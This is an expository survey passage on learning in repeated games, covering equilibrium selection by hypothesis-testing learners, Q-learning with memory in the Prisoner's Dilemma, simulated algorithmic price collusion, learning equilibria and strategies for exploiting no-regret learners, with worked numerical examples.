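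The players do not need a prior that includes the opponent's true strategy. If their hypotheses are wrong, a test will eventually reject them, and random draws will at some point produce hypotheses that are close to correct for both players at once. Each player then plays nearly a best reply to the other's actual strategy, so their strategies are close to a repeated-game equilibrium, and the tests rarely reject their hypotheses.

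Play does not stay near equilibrium forever, because a test on a limited number of moves occasionally rejects a correct hypothesis. But Foster and Young show that, for any small ε, the players can set up their tests so that in at least a share 1 − ε of rounds, their strategies from that round on form an ε-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. For example, if spells near equilibrium last 10,000 rounds on average and the searches between them last 100, play is near equilibrium in about 99% of rounds.

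### Exploring less when payoffs are high

A repeated game usually has many equilibria, so it also matters which ones the players spend time near. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, show that this depends on how often satisfied players experiment. They build on Foster and Young's approach and on a 2022 paper by Jindani, who combined, in two-player repeated games, hypothesis testing with experiments that depend on payoffs.

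Wang and Wu's players react to the last L rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with L = 1, Ann's belief about Bob consists of five probabilities that he cooperates, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Learning proceeds in epochs of many rounds, each with four steps:

1. The players keep their strategies fixed and record what they observe.
2. Each player decides at random whether to run a test. The test compares how well the data fit the strategy that explains them best and how well they fit the best explanation within a small distance of the player's belief. If the difference is too large, the player rejects the belief.
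3. A player who rejects a belief draws a new one at random, and every belief has a positive chance. A player whose belief passes usually keeps it but sometimes explores, which means drawing a new one anyway. A player who did not run a test keeps the old belief.
4. Each player adopts a smoothed best reply to their belief, which favours better actions but gives every action some probability.

The players do not need to know each other's payoffs, so the procedure is uncoupled. A player whose belief passes the test explores with probability

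ξ^f(V),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1, V is the total discounted payoff the player expects, and f is an increasing function. Because ξ is below 1, players who expect higher payoffs explore less often.

Suppose that f(V) = V and δ = 0.9. Steady mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 in total, and steady mutual defection is worth 2. To see the effect, suppose that these are the only two equilibria and that play is equally likely to move to either after a player explores:

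| ξ | Chance of exploring at mutual defection | Chance of exploring at mutual cooperation | Share of time spent at mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 5.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.000064 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.01% |

A combination of beliefs and strategies is stochastically stable if the share of time the players spend there does not shrink to zero as ξ approaches zero. In this example, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, but only mutual cooperation is stochastically stable.

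### The payoff of the worst-off player

Wang and Wu prove that the stochastically stable combinations are approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest value of f(V) among the players. If all players have the same f, learning selects the equilibria that give the worst-off player the highest payoff.

The proof compares how hard it is to leave and to enter each equilibrium. The player with the lowest f(V) is the most likely to explore, and a single new belief can change that player's strategy so much that everyone's beliefs become wrong. If all players then run a test, they reject their beliefs and may draw those of any other equilibrium. Leaving an equilibrium therefore requires one rare event, whose probability depends on the worst-off player's payoff, while entering one requires no further rare event. As ξ falls, the players spend almost all their time in the equilibria that are hardest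 to leave. Mistaken tests could disrupt this, so the epochs must be long enough to make them rarer than exploration.

At δ = 0.9, one round of recall is enough to sustain mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and no outcome gives both players more. If the smoothing and test tolerance are small enough, the selected equilibria therefore consist almost entirely of mutual cooperation.

This depends on the link between payoffs and exploration. If players explored equally often regardless of their payoffs, all the approximate equilibria would be equally hard to leave, so by the same argument all of them, including mutual defection, would be stochastically stable.

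A player can also gain by exploring more readily than the other. Suppose Ann uses f(V) = V and Bob uses f(V) = V/2. Learning then favours equilibria in which Bob earns twice as much as Ann, because he would be the first to leave an equilibrium that gave him a smaller share. With enough patience and recall, he would get close to 0.75 a round and she about 0.375.

The theorem describes a limit and gives little information about how long the players take to reach it. Ann's belief has to be right even about what Bob does after a defection, and she can check this only when someone defects. During steady cooperation, players defect only because their best replies are smoothed. Wang and Wu's conditions guarantee that no deviation gains more than 0.05 a round at δ = 0.9 only if there is so little smoothing that a player defects with a probability of about 3 × 10^−39 per round, so an epoch would have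 to last more than 10^38 rounds.

### Longer recall and collusion between firms

If the other settings stay the same, longer recall never lowers the selected minimum value of f(V). A player who remembers L + 1 rounds can ignore the oldest one and use any strategy based on the last L, so the set of equilibria to choose from never shrinks. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at δ = 0.9, one round of recall already makes mutual cooperation possible, so more recall adds almost nothing.

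Wang and Wu apply their theory to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs, produce whole units and face a price of 12 minus total output. In a one-shot equilibrium, each produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If each produced 3, the price would be 6 and each would earn 18, but either firm could then earn 20 by producing 4 or 5 while the other stayed at 3.

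Wang and Wu measure collusion with an index that is 0 if the worst-off firm earns its one-shot equilibrium profit and 1 if it earns an equal share of the highest possible joint profit. In the example, a profit of 16 gives an index of 0 and a profit of 18 gives 1. Their main result is that, under certain conditions, the index is positive in every stochastically stable combination. If the firms are identical, their profits can get arbitrarily close to the best that equal outputs allow, so the index in the example can get close to 1.

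The proof constructs a collusive equilibrium with temporary punishments. The firms produce the collusive quantities until they observe a deviation, return to the one-shot quantities for a fixed number of rounds, and then collude again. In the example, a firm gains 2 by deviating and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so two rounds are enough to deter patient firms. The folk theorem guarantees only that collusive equilibria exist, but learning selects the equilibria in which the worst-off firm earns most, so every selected equilibrium must give that firm at least about as much profit as this one. Producing the one-shot quantities in every round remains an equilibrium, but the firms rarely stay there.

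The result requires firms to be patient enough, remember enough rounds and observe each other's output with little error. Some combination of outputs must also give every firm a higher payoff than the one-shot equilibrium does. The firms all use the same exploration function, and someone has to choose the other learning settings to suit the game.

The procedure also requires a lot of knowledge and coordination. Each firm must know the demand curve, its own costs and how the signals it sees depend on everyone's output. All firms must begin and end their epochs together. They must also restart the game repeatedly within an epoch so that the opening rounds, when no one has a full record of past outputs, occur often enough to test. Real competitors cannot restart their market, and firms that agreed on common epochs would already be coordinating. Wang and Wu leave a decentralised version to future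 work.

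## Q-learning with memory of past rounds

The firms in Wang and Wu's model hold explicit beliefs about each other's strategies and must know the demand curve to choose their replies. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single decision-maker, requires neither. A Q-learner keeps a score for each action in each situation and usually takes the highest-scoring action. If the situation includes what both players did in the last round, the learner can discover that defecting in one round leads to a worse situation in the next, and so learn to cooperate with an opponent who reciprocates.

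### The update rule

With a memory of one round, Ann is always in one of four situations, or states: both players cooperated, she cooperated alone, she defected alone, or both defected. She has two actions in each state, so her table contains eight numbers. The number Q(s, a) estimates her total discounted payoff if she takes action a in state s and plays as well as she can afterwards. After each round she adjusts one of the eight:

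Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + δ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the payoff she has just received, s′ is the new state, δ is the discount factor and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new one, which is the payoff plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state.

Suppose δ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and both players cooperated in the last round. In that state, Ann's number is 5.0 for cooperating and 4.0 for defecting. Both cooperate again, so Ann earns 0.6 and the state stays the same. The fresh estimate is 0.6 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 5.1, and her number for cooperating rises to 5.01. If both keep cooperating, that number approaches 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.

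If she defects as an experiment, she earns 1.0 and moves to the state in which she defected alone. Bob has usually punished her there, so her best number in that state is only 2.0. The fresh estimate is 1.0 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.8, and her number for defecting falls from 4.0 to 3.88, even though defecting earned her more that round than cooperating would have.

Ann would never learn this if she always took the action with the highest number. Most studies therefore use ε-greedy exploration, in which the player tries a random action with a small probability ε.

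### One learner and two learners

If Bob's strategy never changes and depends only on the last round, Ann faces an ordinary decision problem with four states. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning finds the best strategy in such problems under certain conditions, including that the learner keeps trying every action in every state.

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, worked out the best replies to several fixed strategies. With payoffs of 0.6, 0.2, 1.0 and 0, their formulas give these replies to tit-for-tat:

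| Discount factor | Best reply to tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Always defect |
| Between 0.25 and 2/3 | Alternate between cooperating and defecting |
| Above 2/3 | Always cooperate |

A patient Q-learner therefore cooperates with tit-for-tat, whereas multiplicative weights learns to defect against it.

The condition about trying every action matters in practice. Usui and Ueda also ran a Q-learner against an opponent who cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. In their game, mutual cooperation pays 4, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 6 and a lone cooperator 0, so cooperating with this opponent pays off only if δ is above 0.4. At δ = 0.2, the learner should have defected, but it learned to cooperate after mutual cooperation. Its first defection ended the opponent's cooperation for good, so it could update its value for defecting in that state only once. When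 Usui and Ueda let the opponent make mistakes 1% of the time, the players returned to mutual cooperation often enough for the learner to learn to always defect.

If Bob is learning too, his strategy changes while Ann is estimating the value of her replies to it. Her low estimate for defecting may reflect punishments that Bob has since abandoned. The 1992 proof does not apply because it assumes a fixed environment, so the two learners may settle on strategies that are not best replies, or may not settle at all.

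The players can avoid this problem by taking turns. In Usui and Ueda's model, Ann learns while Bob's strategy stays fixed, then Bob learns while hers does, and so on. Each turn ends in a best reply, but the sequence can still end cooperation. Suppose δ = 0.9 and Bob starts with tit-for-tat. Ann learns to always cooperate. Bob then learns to always defect, because she no longer punishes him, and Ann learns to defect as well. Fifteen of the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies lead to constant mutual defection if Bob starts with them. The exception is cooperating only after mutual cooperation, which is a best reply to itself.

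In *Limiting Dynamics for Q-Learning with Memory One*, Meylahn and Janssen (2022) used computer algebra to map such chains of best replies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Hawk-Dove, a game in which each player wants to be aggressive against a peaceful opponent. They also showed that a form of Q-learning that updates from batches of rounds follows these chains.

### Memory-one pairs that can last

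Two identical Q-learners can stay with a memory-one strategy only if it is a best reply to itself in each of the four states. Usui and Ueda tested all sixteen strategies and found three that pass for a range of discount factors:

| Strategy | When the player cooperates | Condition with payoffs 0.6, 0.2, 1.0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Never | Any δ |
| Permanent punishment with one round of memory | After mutual cooperation | δ > (1.0 − 0.6) / (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.5 |
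| Win-stay, lose-shift | After mutual cooperation or mutual defection | δ > (1.0 − 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 1, so never |

Tit-for-tat fails for the same reason that it is not subgame perfect, except with special payoffs and at a single exact discount factor.

A player using win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats an action that earned 0.6 or 1.0 and switches after earning 0 or 0.2. If Ann defects against a Bob who does this, both defect in the next round, then both cooperate again. She gains 0.4 at once and loses 0.4 one round later, so any discounting makes the defection profitable. If mutual cooperation paid 0.7 instead of 0.6, she would gain 0.3 and lose 0.5, and the defection would be unprofitable for δ above 0.6. Meylahn and Janssen found that win-stay, lose-shift is the only strategy pair that can be an equilibrium in all three of their games, but whether it is one depends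 on the payoffs.

Permanent punishment is therefore the only cooperative rest point for two identical players in this Prisoner's Dilemma, but it rarely sustains cooperation when the players explore. If each player takes the wrong action 1% of the time, one of them defects alone after an average of about fifty rounds of cooperation. Both then defect until they happen to cooperate by mistake in the same round, which takes about 10,000 rounds. In the long run, they spend about 0.5% of the time in the state of mutual cooperation and earn about 0.21 a round.

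A second round of memory allows cooperation to recover after a defection. Suppose each player cooperates only if the players' actions matched in each of the last two rounds. After a lone defection, both players defect twice and then cooperate again. The defector gains 0.4 at first and then loses 0.4 in each of the next two rounds, so this pair of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is at least about 0.62. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) extends Usui and Ueda's framework to strategies with two rounds of memory.

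### How starting values and exploration affect the result

Knowing the rest points is not enough to know which one the learners reach. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that Q-learners who start out defecting can end up cooperating in self-play, where both players use the same Q-table. The result depends on "optimistic" starting values, meaning that the initial value of cooperation is higher than what constant defection actually earns.

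In this example, the payoffs are 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection, with δ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and no exploration. After mutual defection, the starting values are 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. After mutual cooperation, they are 5 and 6. Both copies therefore start by defecting in every state.

1. Mutual defection is really worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, so the value of defecting after mutual defection drifts down from 4. After 69 rounds it falls below 3, and both copies cooperate.
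2. They still prefer to defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two outcomes. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation drops from 6 towards about 3.9. Twelve rounds later it is below 5.
3. Both copies now cooperate after mutual cooperation too. The value of doing so rises towards 6, and they never change again.

Different starting values lead to different outcomes. In each row below, the values of defecting start at 4 and 6 as before.

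| Starting value of cooperating after mutual defection | Starting value of cooperating after mutual cooperation | Final behaviour | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | Constant defection | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | Alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection | 0.4 |
| 3 | 5 | Constant cooperation | 0.6 |

Without exploration, the two copies always choose the same action, like the identical bandit algorithms in *The Illusion of Collusion*, so they never receive the payoffs of 1.0 and 0. The copies in the last row reach win-stay, lose-shift even though it is not an equilibrium of this game. After mutual cooperation, defecting once would be worth 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 6 = 6.04, slightly more than the 6 from cooperating. Bertrand and colleagues exclude such games by assuming that δ is high enough for win-stay, lose-shift to be a rest point. If the payoff for mutual cooperation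 were 0.7, for instance, defecting once would be worth 6.85 and cooperating 7.

Their second theorem allows exploration. If ε and α are small enough, the copies reach a cooperative strategy with a probability as close to 1 as desired, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. Cooperative strategies here include win-stay, lose-shift and the alternating behaviour from the second row of the table. The theorem guarantees that the learners reach one of these strategies, but not that they keep it under endless exploration.

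In simulations with δ = 0.6, Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 trials of 2,000 rounds for each combination of ε and α. Smaller values made cooperation more likely, and at ε = 0.2 the learners never cooperated. They also trained a neural network in place of the table. It played 500 rounds against a random opponent, then played against itself, and reached win-stay, lose-shift after roughly 6,000 rounds.

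The proofs rely on self-play. Two learners with separate tables have different experiences, so they can see each other's lone defections from both sides. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn in which such learners keep switching between strategies but play win-stay, lose-shift most of the time. Nobody has yet extended the proofs to separate learners.

### Q-learners that set prices

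Economists became interested in these learners because many firms let software set their prices. If two pricing programs can learn to punish each other's price cuts, they may keep prices high without an agreement between the firms. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested this in simulated markets, and much of the later debate responds to its results.

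In their main experiment, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each period, both firms choose one of 15 prices, and customers buy one of the two products or neither. The one-shot equilibrium price is about 1.47, and the firms' joint profit is highest at about 1.92. Each firm sees both prices from the previous period, so its table has 225 states and 3,375 numbers. The discount factor is 0.95.

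The starting values assume that the rival chooses prices at random. Both programs explore heavily at first, then less and less. Calvano and colleagues stopped a session once neither program's preferred action in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. They ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, and nearly all sessions met this condition.

The profit gain is 0% if the firms earn the one-shot equilibrium profit and 100% if they earn the highest joint profit. Average profit gains ranged from 70% to 90%. At a representative setting the gain was 85%, with each firm earning about 0.32 per period, compared with 0.22 in the one-shot equilibrium and 0.34 at the joint maximum.

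High prices alone do not show that the programs learned to reward and punish, because programs that had not learned that cutting prices is profitable would also charge high prices. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked what happens when collusion cannot be an equilibrium. Programs without memory cannot punish, and they earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid alone would explain. Punishment should also not deter programs that give little weight to future profits. At a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain was 16%, of which the price grid could explain about 12 points. The profit gain rose slightly at still lower discount factors, which the theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suggest that a lower discount factor also speeds up the updating, which can disrupt learning.

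### Forcing a price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested for punishment more directly, using the strategies the programs had settled on. They forced one program to cut its price for a single period to the level that maximised its profit in that period, then let both programs follow their learned strategies again.

When one program was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own price in the next period. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back gradually, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first program's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

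After a small forced price cut, both programs charged less than the forced price before recovering. A stable system that simply drifted back to its resting point would not do this. Punishments were also harsher at the settings with higher profit gains, with a correlation of 0.76.

The programs never learned permanent punishment, because exploration would soon have trapped them in it. In 92% of sessions, they returned to their usual prices from all 225 states. With 15 prices, unlike with only two actions, one round of memory can support a punishment that lasts several rounds, because the current price level can indicate how far the recovery has progressed.

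### How many sessions end in equilibrium

A single forced price cut tests only one kind of deviation. To test the rest, Calvano and colleagues fixed each program's final strategy and calculated the other's true best reply to it. Since the fixed program reacts only to the last period's prices, no strategy with a longer memory could do better than this reply. If both programs choose their best replies in the states they visit, their strategies are an equilibrium of the repeated game.

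At the representative setting, this was true in about half of the sessions:

| Final prices | Share of sessions | Both play best replies |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| Cycle of two periods | 23.8% | 29.4% |
| Longer cycle | 11.9% | 2.5% |
| All sessions | 100% | 50.5% |

In the other half, the programs were usually close to a best reply. Across all sessions, a program could have raised its discounted profit by only 0.2% on average by switching to its best reply. Many of the failures arose because the ideal price lay between two prices on the grid. The programs very rarely reached a subgame-perfect equilibrium because they had seldom visited many of the 225 states. Even so, the average loss over all states was below 2%.

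These figures measure equilibrium at the end of learning, when the programs have almost stopped exploring. The programs may be far from equilibrium during learning, and Calvano and colleagues leave open whether a clever rival could exploit them then.

### Slow learning and incomplete exploration

The programs settle slowly, taking 850,000 periods on average at the midpoint of the settings. That would be about eight years if firms changed prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the strategies settle, and that firms could train their programs in simulations before using them.

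Calvano and colleagues tested such training by taking programs that had already settled, pairing each with a new partner and turning off exploration. The average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned was useful only with its original partner. The new pairs then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, although not quite to the original level. Calvano and colleagues did not test programs that update many similar states at once, which should learn faster than ones that adjust a single number per period.

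Another objection is that high prices may result from insufficient exploration, with punishment playing little part. Earlier work gives this some support. Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found in 2008 that Q-learners in a Cournot market produced less than the one-shot equilibrium quantities, and even less when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Such learners cannot deter each other, so Calvano and colleagues attribute the result to a failure to learn the best strategy.

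Some of Calvano and colleagues' results also support this. When exploration is limited, their programs often fail to reach mutual best replies, yet the profit gain never falls below about 70%. The correlation between profit gain and equilibrium play across settings is only 0.12, so high profits in these simulations do not depend on reaching an exact equilibrium. However, the programs' average loss from not playing best replies never exceeded 1.2% at any setting, and equilibrium became more common as exploration increased. If the high prices came only from too little exploration, more exploration should have lowered them, but profit gains were generally highest when the programs explored a lot and learned slowly.

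Starting values matter here too. When Calvano and colleagues started the programs with values that fit a rival that always charges the one-shot price, the profit gain was lower but still well above 70%. When they set all values to the same high number and turned off random exploration, the programs colluded almost perfectly. This result is weak evidence of punishment. Like Bertrand and colleagues' copies, two programs that start with the same table, never randomise and break ties the same way always make the same choice, so they never learn what undercutting would earn.

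Collusion weakens but persists when there are more than two firms or when a firm enters and leaves the market at random. The profit gain was 64% with three firms, 56% with four, and below 60% with random entry and exit. In the random-entry experiment, fewer than 10% of sessions ended in equilibrium and many price cuts were profitable, so deterrence supports the high prices much less than it does with two permanent firms.

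Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret because firms rarely disclose their software. Bertrand and colleagues describe a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and others. Pricing algorithms spread among the stations after 2017, and profit margins rose only where several competitors used them. This fits algorithmic collusion, but we cannot tell from margins alone whether the programs were punishing price cuts.

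### Which payoffs learners with finite memory can reach

Simulations cover one market at a time, while folk theorems describe all the payoffs that some equilibrium can support. The usual folk theorems let strategies depend on the whole history of play, which no finite table can represent. According to Calvano and colleagues, Mehmet Barlo, Guilherme Carmona and Hamid Sabourian proved folk theorems for players with bounded memory, in 2009 for games with infinitely many actions and in 2016 for games with finitely many. Wang and Wu also cite a 2011 version by George Mailath and Wojciech Olszewski for players who observe each other's actions almost perfectly.

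*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) connects these theorems to learning by players with finite recall. It covers Q-learning and a family of gradual adjustment rules that includes gradient learning and the replicator dynamic. The set of payoffs that these players can learn corresponds closely to the set in the finite-recall folk theorem, so their payoffs can range from competitive to collusive.

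Because Q-learning players usually continue to explore, their Q-tables can converge to values that correspond to an equilibrium without their actual payoffs converging to that equilibrium's payoff. For example, the strategy of cooperating only after mutual cooperation has an equilibrium payoff of 0.6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but two players who use it and make mistakes 1% of the time earn about 0.21.

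Wang and Wu also cite a 2026 paper by Álvaro Cartea and others, which describes the learnable payoffs when players use smooth fictitious play, a version of fictitious play with slightly random replies. That result covers repeated potential games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a single function tracks what each player gains by changing action.

Like the folk theorem, these results describe which payoffs learning can reach, but not which one a given pair will reach. For Q-learners, that depends on the starting values, the amount of exploration and chance. Wang and Wu's selection theorem gives a more precise answer, but only for players who test their beliefs and explore less when they expect higher payoffs.

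## Choosing a learning algorithm as a move in the game

Calvano and colleagues gave both pricing programs the same learning algorithm. In a real market, each firm chooses its own, and a firm that knows how its rival's program learns may do better with a different one. A learning algorithm is a history-dependent strategy, so we can ask whether two algorithms are best replies to each other.

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, treated the choice of algorithm as a move in a game between the people who design the players. Ann and Bob each pick an algorithm before the first round, the algorithms play every round, and each player receives the resulting average payoff. Any history-dependent strategy counts as an algorithm, so when both players know the stage game, an equilibrium of this game over algorithms is a repeated-game equilibrium.

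In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium if payoffs are long-run averages, and two players who use multiplicative weights are nearly in equilibrium. If Bob uses multiplicative weights, his probability of cooperating shrinks towards zero whatever Ann does, so in the long run she cannot earn more than 0.2 a round, which she earns by learning to defect too.

### Learning equilibrium

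Ann and Bob may not know the payoffs when they choose their algorithms. Brafman and Tennenholtz call a pair of algorithms a learning equilibrium if, for every possible payoff matrix, neither player can raise their long-run average payoff by switching to another algorithm. In an efficient learning equilibrium, within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of actions, both players must also earn nearly what a Nash equilibrium of the stage game would give them, and any deviation must become unprofitable.

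Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that an efficient learning equilibrium always exists if the players see each other's actions and payoffs. Their algorithm first visits every cell of the matrix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann would cooperate twice and defect twice while Bob alternated, which reveals all the payoffs in four rounds. The players then compute a Nash equilibrium of the stage game and play it, which here means mutual defection from the fifth round on. If either player departs from the plan, the other punishes them. Brafman and Tennenholtz also construct a version that aims for the largest joint payoff, which in this game comes from mutual cooperation. If players cannot see each other's payoffs, an efficient learning equilibrium may not exist.

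*Robust Learning Equilibrium* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2012) gives an example with two Prisoner's Dilemmas, where only one player knows which game they are in. In both games, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Action a means defection in one game and cooperation in the other. A third action, n, gives both players 0 in nearly every case.

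Suppose both players alternate between a and b, and switch permanently to n if the payoffs stop alternating between 1 and 5. Each averages 3 in either game, and a player who deviates averages at most 1, so this is a learning equilibrium. But if both start with n by mistake, they keep playing n and earn 0, although in one of the games a player could then earn 1 by switching to b. A robust learning equilibrium must remain an equilibrium after any finite run of mistakes, much as subgame perfection requires best replies after every history, so this one is not robust.

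### Two learners that are not in equilibrium

In the following game, Ann chooses a row and Bob a column, and Ann's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0.2, 1.0 | 1.0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0.8, 1.0 |

Up always earns Ann 0.2 more than down. If both players use multiplicative weights, she therefore learns to play up, Bob learns to play left, and she ends up with 0.2 a round. The pair (up, left) is the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

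Ann would do much better if she stopped learning and played up with a fixed probability below one half. Bob's better action would then be right, and his algorithm would learn to play it. If she plays up 40% of the time, she earns 0.88 a round once he has learned. Over 10,000 rounds with Bob's usual learning rate, she averages about 0.85, including the few hundred rounds in which he still tends to play left.

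When both players learn, Ann has no external regret. She also has no policy regret by the 2018 definition, because Bob's algorithm is stable. Their play settles on a one-shot equilibrium that is also a policy equilibrium, but their algorithms are not best replies to each other.

Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, measure this problem as the ratio of the most a player can earn by deviating to what the player earns by following the algorithm. In the game above, the ratio is close to 4.5, because Ann can earn arbitrarily close to 0.9 a round by deviating and earns 0.2 by learning. They prove that the ratio has no upper limit for fictitious play or for regret matching, which plays each action in proportion to its positive regret. Adding the same amount to both of Ann's payoffs in the right-hand column raises what she can earn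 by deviating but leaves what she earns by learning at 0.2, so the ratio can grow without limit.

Bajaj and colleagues repair both algorithms by adding a punishment. For example, each player follows fictitious play as long as the other does, but if the other deviates, the player permanently holds them to a low payoff. In this game, Bob would respond to Ann's deviation by always playing left, which limits her to 0.2, so she gains nothing. If a player deviates before all the payoffs are known, the punisher assumes that the deviator's unknown payoffs are 0, and recalculates after seeing a payoff that proves this wrong. The repaired algorithms are best replies to each other if the punishment payoff is no higher than what the original algorithm earns.

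### Leading a learner

Ann's fixed mixture is an example of leadership. In a Stackelberg game, one player publicly commits to a mixed strategy and the other then chooses a best reply. The Stackelberg value is the leader's payoff under the best commitment, which is 0.9 for Ann in this game.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a planning player can get arbitrarily close to this value per round against any learner with vanishing external regret, provided the learner has no weakly dominated action. The planner plays a mixture close to the leader's strategy, chosen so that the learner has only one best reply. Each round in which the learner plays anything else adds to its regret, so the share of such rounds goes to zero.

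Against a learner with vanishing swap regret, the planner cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value. To see why, we can group the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, that action must be nearly a best reply to the planner's average play, or the learner would gain by replacing it throughout the group. So the planner's average payoff in each group is what some commitment would have earned, and no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner if the game is constant-sum or the learner has only two actions, since with two actions low external regret implies low swap regret.

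The planner can do better against mean-based learners, which follow past averages. Such a learner plays an action with probability close to zero if that action's total payoff so far is far below another's. Multiplicative weights and Exp3 are both mean-based.

Deng and colleagues demonstrate the advantage in a game where the learner has three actions. This version replaces one very small payoff in their example with 0.1:

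| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Ann would like to play bottom while Bob plays right. But if she commits to playing bottom more than half the time, his best reply is middle. If she plays it less often, she earns at most 0 on average when he plays right. Her Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now suppose Ann plans over 1,000 rounds and Bob always plays the action with the highest total so far, choosing left in the first round, when the totals are tied.

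| Rounds | Ann plays | Bob plays | Bob's totals for left, middle and right at the end | Ann earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

Ann averages 0.9 a round. She loses nothing in the first phase, which gives middle such a poor record that it takes 500 rounds of bottom to recover. During most of those rounds, Bob plays right, although middle would earn him 1 every time. If she kept playing bottom beyond round 1,000, he would switch to middle and she would lose 2 a round.

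Bob earns 0 in total, and no fixed action would have earned him more, so he has no external regret. His swap regret is 450, because he would have earned that much more by playing middle whenever he played right. Ann has no external regret either, since her best fixed action against Bob's actual moves, bottom, would also have earned 900. Their average play is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium of the stage game, and it gives the planner far more than any commitment could earn.

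The planner can do worse against two or more learners than against one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the planner earns less than the Stackelberg value. The two learners may settle on correlated play that is worse for the planner than any Nash equilibrium between them.

### When learning is a best reply to learning

Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, asked when two algorithms with vanishing swap regret form an equilibrium of the game in which each player chooses a learning algorithm. When both players use such algorithms, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, but either player could instead earn their own Stackelberg value by committing to a strategy and letting the other adapt to it. Under a mild condition on the payoffs, some pair of these algorithms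 is therefore an approximate equilibrium exactly when some correlated equilibrium gives both players their Stackelberg values. Every pair is an approximate equilibrium exactly when every correlated equilibrium gives both players those values.

| Game | Stackelberg values (Ann, Bob) | Payoffs in correlated equilibria | Are two swap-regret learners in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.2, 0.2 | Always 0.2, 0.2 | Always |
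| Stag Hunt | 1.0, 1.0 | Include 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5, 0.5 | Only if they learn to hunt the stag |
| Up/down game | 0.9, 1.0 | Always 0.2, 1.0 | Never |

In the Stag Hunt, a player whose algorithm has learned to hunt hares would gain by hunting the stag in every round until the other player learned to join in.

Brown and colleagues also prove that in almost all games without a pure Nash equilibrium, no pair of swap-regret learners is in equilibrium. For both players to earn their Stackelberg values in the same correlated equilibrium, play would have to match both leader solutions at once. In almost all games, each player has only one leader solution, and the follower plays a single action in it. Both players would then be playing single actions that are best replies to each other, which is a pure Nash equilibrium. Zero-sum games such as Matching Pennies are an exception, because leading gives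 no advantage in them.

A stronger regret guarantee can lower a player's payoff. Brown and colleagues describe games in which a player facing an opponent with low swap regret may gain, and cannot lose, by switching from minimising swap regret to minimising external regret. *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026) reports experiments in which players usually earned less after switching to a swap-regret algorithm, while their opponents earned more. This was mostly because Blum and Mansour's method divides the payoffs among several copies of an external-regret algorithm, so each copy learns more slowly. Raising the learning rate to compensate gave more promising results, so the experiments are weak evidence against swap regret itself.

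### Algorithms that no other algorithm dominates

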